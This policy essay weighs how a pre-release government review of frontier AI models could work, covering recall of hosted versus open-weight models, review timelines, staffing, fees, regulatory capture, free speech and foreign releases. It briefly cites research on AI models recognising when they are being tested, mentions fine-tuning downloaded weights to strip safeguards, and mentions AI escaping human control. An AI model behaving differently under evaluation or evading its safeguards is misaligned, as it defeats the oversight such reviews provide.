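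The incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it could resume most testing only around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash during the pause. A review system with a fixed deadline and one main laboratory would have had to delay that model or let it through with fewer tests.

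### Can a release be undone?

Drug regulators can accept weaker evidence more easily when they can reverse a decision. Whether a decision to release an AI model can be reversed depends on how the developer releases it.

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer can also add a filter overnight, block an abusive customer or search usage records for abuse. A regulator could therefore demand evidence from real use, as the EMA did for vaccines. But withdrawing a hosted model won't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with it.

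Users can run a downloadable model wherever they choose, keep their copies after the developer withdraws it, and train it further to remove its safeguards. A regulator can stop the supply of a vaccine, but anyone can copy a model file almost for free. Evidence from real use is also harder to collect. Carpenter and Ezell noted that the businesses running openly released models often lack the staff and procedures that let a regulator check on them.

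Open models help testing because outside researchers can examine them without asking the developer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied test recognition in 37 open models, which would have been difficult with models that only their developers could inspect. Very large models need expensive hardware, so not everyone who downloads one can run it. This slows misuse by amateurs more than by governments or well-funded criminals.

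If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, people could still download it after the developer withdraws it. A regulator would therefore have to check the developer's security before relying on a promise to withdraw the model.

The same test results could reasonably justify offering a model to a limited group on the developer's own servers but not publishing its weights. A developer that had finished its automated tests but not its study with expert teams might offer limited access and end it if the study went badly. Published weights could not be recalled, so the study would come too late to help decide whether to release that model.

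## What would a fast review of AI models look like, and would it fit the release cycle?

Reviewers could start on checkpoints before a model is finished, much as the EMA read BioNTech's animal studies while the vaccine trial was still running. This would save weeks, but they would have to repeat some of the work on the final model. Whether a serious review could keep up with companies that release a model every six weeks depends largely on how much they have to repeat.

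### Three designs

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) contains the most detailed plan. It borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. A developer would need the regulator's consent at several points instead of only at the end. The plan covers models whose training uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's 2023 order.

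| Stage | What the developer does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Early planning | Reports how much computing power it will use | Checks whether the plan covers the model |
| Before training | Forecasts the model's abilities and describes its security | Authorizes or refuses training |
| Training | Tests checkpoints and plans the final tests | Compares results with forecasts and sets the requirements for release |
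| Final testing | Runs the agreed tests and sends results as they arrive | Repeats a sample of the tests, then permits or refuses release |
| After release | Reports incidents and planned changes | Inspects the company and can suspend permission |

Most unusually, the developer forecasts before training how well the model will score at each checkpoint, with a margin of error. If a checkpoint scores far above the forecast, the developer must revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. In extreme cases the regulator can pause training. The developer therefore risks a pause if it forecasts too low, and paying for unnecessary safeguards if it forecasts too high.

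Salvador assumed that developers brought out a new generation every one to two years, so the regulator would have only a few projects at a time. That assumption no longer holds. The computing threshold also becomes less useful over time, as Salvador recognized. By one estimate in the plan, a model with the abilities expected at the threshold would cost over $150 million to train in 2024 but only $1 million by 2028. The regulator would want to raise the threshold to limit its workload, but also to lower it to keep catching dangerous models.

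In the August memo for Third Way, Sexton describes what a review should achieve but leaves the steps open. Besides early access for defenders, Sexton calls for testing throughout development and after release, and for a time limit on every decision to block or allow a model. Intelligence agencies would also contribute, because classified information might change the decision. Sexton sets no deadline for the review itself.

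The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on who reviews the models. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers, but many work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. They would probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting government pressure.

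### How long a release would wait

Suppose, for illustration, that a full review takes 60 working days, close to the 76 calendar days (about 54 working days) that the EMA spent on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Suppose also that reviewers can do 40 days of this work on checkpoints while training continues. If they have to repeat a share *r* of that early work on the final model, the delay after training is 20 + 40*r* working days.

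| Early work repeated | Delay in working days | Delay in calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 28 |
| A quarter | 30 | 42 |
| Half | 40 | 56 |
| All | 60 | 84 |

If reviewers have to repeat everything, starting early saves no time and wastes 40 days of their work.

The American proposals for access before release set the access period in calendar days. The next table converts these periods to working days and shows how much early work reviewers could repeat in that time.

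| Access before release | Working days | Early work that reviewers could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three weeks, as Ball and Frazier suggested | 10 to 15 | The review does not fit |
| 30 days, the maximum in the executive order | 21.4 | 4% |
| 43 days, if trusted partners then have the model for 13 days | 30.7 | 27% |
| 45 days, as in Senator Warner's bill | 32.1 | 30% |

Thirty days would leave reviewers almost no time to repeat work. The order would allow a reasonable review only if officials used all 30 days and kept testing while trusted partners had the model. Warner's 45 days would be enough if reviewers had to redo less than a third of the work they did on checkpoints.

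Whether reviewers could keep to that depends on what they are checking. An inspection of the developer's security should still be valid when training ends, and reviewers can write their test questions at any time. Results on dangerous capabilities go out of date more easily. Salvador would have the developer repeat a large sample of the tests after any further training. Repeating automated tests might add only a day or two. A study in which teams of experts work with and without the model could take three weeks, or 15 of the 20 working days left for the final model, so reviewers would hardly have time to run it twice.

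Companies already spend time on safety tests and government briefings before a release, so only part of the review period would be added delay. If this work takes three or four weeks and the regulator's staff do their review at the same time, a 42-day review would add only two or three weeks.

Updates are harder to fit in. Forty working days is eight weeks, which is longer than OpenAI's average gap between releases. A company may finish training an update before reviewers can spend 40 working days on its checkpoints. The 60-day review would suit a newly trained model, but a regulator would need something shorter for most updates, such as a change control plan.

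### How many reviewers it would take

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released about 17 models a year between them. To allow for other developers, suppose a regulator reviews 24 models a year and assigns ten people to each for 60 days. That takes 14,400 person-days (24 × 60 × 10). If each person works 220 days a year, the regulator needs about 65 reviewers.

The real number would be higher. Repeating a quarter of the early work would lengthen each review to 70 days and raise the total to 76 people. Releases also come in bunches, such as Anthropic's and Google's on consecutive days in November. With 24 reviews of 70 days each in a year of 250 working days, an average of 6.7 would be under way at once. If models arrived at random, more than nine would be under way on about one day in seven. The regulator would need about 100 people to handle nine at a time, and on the busiest days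 a model would still have to wait.

A lighter review for updates would require far fewer reviewers. If only six of the 24 models needed the full 60 days and the other 18 needed 15 days each, about 29 reviewers would be enough. That is roughly the whole staff of CAISI, which also has other work. The reduction would depend on the regulator correctly judging which updates were minor.

Even 100 reviewers would be a small staff compared with the FAA's certification service, which employs more than 1,400 people according to *Certified Safe*. Finding 100 may still be difficult. Only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government, and those surveyed ranked it below universities and industry for colleagues and for freedom to pursue their own research. Salvador suggests hiring academics for particular reviews and letting trusted developers run routine tests. Letting developers run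 tests would reduce the number of reviewers needed but give the companies more control over the evidence.

### What it would cost, and who would pay

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in May 2026 that each technical employee at CAISI would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, 65 reviewers would cost about $23 million a year, or about $33 million with support staff, contractors and computing at the rates IFP used. The equivalent total for 100 reviewers would be about $50 million.

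CAISI has about $15 million a year, part of which is a temporary loan from another government fund. Before Anthropic revealed Mythos, the White House had asked Congress to give CAISI $27 million for the 2027 budget year. Congress has not decided on the request. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the government is funded by a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

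Other estimates are higher because they cover more than reviews. IFP thought CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it, including setting standards and tracking Chinese AI. Sexton wants at least $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much larger centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up with secure computing facilities. The set-up cost matters for a review body too, because the body would hold models that foreign governments would like to steal.

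The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, about 300 times CAISI's budget. But that money covers roughly 30,000 drugs and devices, so an AI regulator would need only a small fraction of it.

More than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion came from company fees, and an AI regulator could charge fees too. Spread over 24 models, $33 million would be about $1.4 million each, less than half of what the FDA charged for a drug application in 2022. A fee of that size would not stop Google or OpenAI from releasing a model, since Salvador estimated in 2024 that the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train.

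Fees would be riskier in AI than in medicine because so few companies would pay them. If one developer submitted a third of the models, it would supply a third of the fee income, and the regulator might hesitate to annoy it. Companies that pay for a review also expect it to be quick, and the FDA's two-month vouchers showed how a promised date can push reviewers to overlook missing data. Congress could reduce both risks by setting the fee in law, charging it whether or not a model passes, and paying the permanent staff from taxes. A company that pays the fee should get a decision but have no say over the reviewers' targets.

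### Who should decide

Regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the body that regulates them, can happen without bribery if the regulator depends on the companies for money, staff and information. Some current proposals would make this worse. Two House bills, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, would create private auditors called independent verification organizations. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict the model. But the developers would pay the auditors, and Sexton warns that badly designed auditing could become a rubber stamp. Sexton also points out that neither bill requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its release.

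Salvador doubted that private regulators would work, partly because a few models a year could not support a competitive market. That objection is weaker with 24 models a year. Two other objections still hold. Rival auditors have little reason to share what they learn, and each would need access to extremely valuable models.

The White House is considering an arrangement even closer to the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence may let leading AI companies set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. The companies know their models well and could probably write standards quickly, but they would also be deciding how hard their own tests should be. If the government uses private auditors at all, it should assign them to developers and collect the fees itself, so that a strict auditor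 doesn't lose its customers.

If a government office does the job, the opposite danger is that politicians will control it. CAISI's recent history is not encouraging. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported the departure of its director, Chris Fall, in July. NIST, the standards agency that houses the office, now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its website. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. By November the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

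An office in that position could still run good tests, but the public couldn't tell whether it had, and a company that lost a decision could reasonably suspect politics. A law would help, and in June the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Congress could go further by giving the director a fixed term and requiring published reasons for decisions. It could also adopt the Federation's separation of roles, so that an official who wanted to favour a company would have to overrule someone else's written assessment.

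### Small developers and secret rules

Out of Control argues that approval favors the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often can't. Drug approval has had this effect, since mainly large companies get through it.

A high threshold answers part of this objection. A start-up that adapts an existing model or trains a small one would be exempt from review. One that can spend $100 million on training can probably afford a $1.4 million fee, and Salvador would use some of the fee income to help new entrants. But established companies tend to get approval faster and with less evidence because the regulator already knows them. A newcomer with a single model would also have nothing to sell during a six-week review, while Google could keep selling its previous model.

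Secret rules add to the advantage of big companies, because a start-up can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. Officials had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

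The regulator could publish its standard but keep its test questions secret. Salvador suggests that it build a private collection of tests and not tell developers which of their experiments it will repeat. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the criteria that trusted partners must meet to get a model early. Publishing them would make it harder for officials to grant early access as a favour.

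### Free speech and slow rulemaking

*Out of Control* also says that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech would probably be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before anyone has heard it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a carefully written law would survive. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. An appeals court made a similar distinction in the 1990s in *Bernstein*, a case about encryption software. Their view is still a prediction, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

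Even if courts treated a model's release as speech, they could accept a licensing system with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. An unpublished framework would probably not count as a clear standard, and a review with no deadline would not ensure a prompt decision.

The burden of proof is the most awkward part to carry over from drug approval, where the company has to show that its product should be approved. A law could split the burden by requiring the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, and the regulator to show why those results justified a refusal. Such a law would be weaker than drug approval when the evidence was unclear, but much stronger than the present system.

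Tests for particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, might face a stricter standard. The government would have to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher find some support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. A court might accept a similar argument about biological weapons more readily than one about AI escaping human control, for which there is less evidence.

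Writing the rules could take longer than reviewing a model. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would first have to pass a law, because no agency has clear authority over frontier models. The agency would then draft its rules. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final version may need another 90 days of review. Together, the reviews and comment period could take up to 240 days. OpenAI would release about six models in that time at its recent pace, so a pass mark could be out of date before it took effect.

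Congress can exempt an agency from the budget office's reviews. It could also put the duty to test into law and leave the details to agency guidance, which the FDA used for Covid-19 vaccines. The agency could then revise a pass mark in weeks. But guidance isn't legally binding, so a refusal to approve a model that relied on guidance alone would be easier to challenge in court.

### Models from abroad

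No American review can delay a release in another country. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model, and CAISI has since assessed it. Sexton's plan would cover any company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, so the government could stop American businesses from selling access to an unapproved model, but the plan would not stop people from downloading the weights.

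This limits what a refusal can achieve. If a foreign model that anyone can download is equally good at finding software flaws, blocking an American one gives defenders little protection and takes away a tool they could use. The regulator should therefore compare each model with what attackers can already get anywhere in the world, allowing for the cost of running a very large model. But a regulator that always matched the most permissive country would end up approving everything.

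Delay could also help foreign competitors. If American companies were six months ahead, a 42-day review of every model would cut their lead once, to about four and a half months. Whether the review is worth that loss depends on how many dangerous models it catches.

A review that starts before training can also protect the lead. Under Salvador's plan, a developer could not begin a large training run until the regulator had checked the security of the data centre. If the check stopped a foreign government from stealing a single frontier model, it could save more of the lead than was lost to the review's delay.
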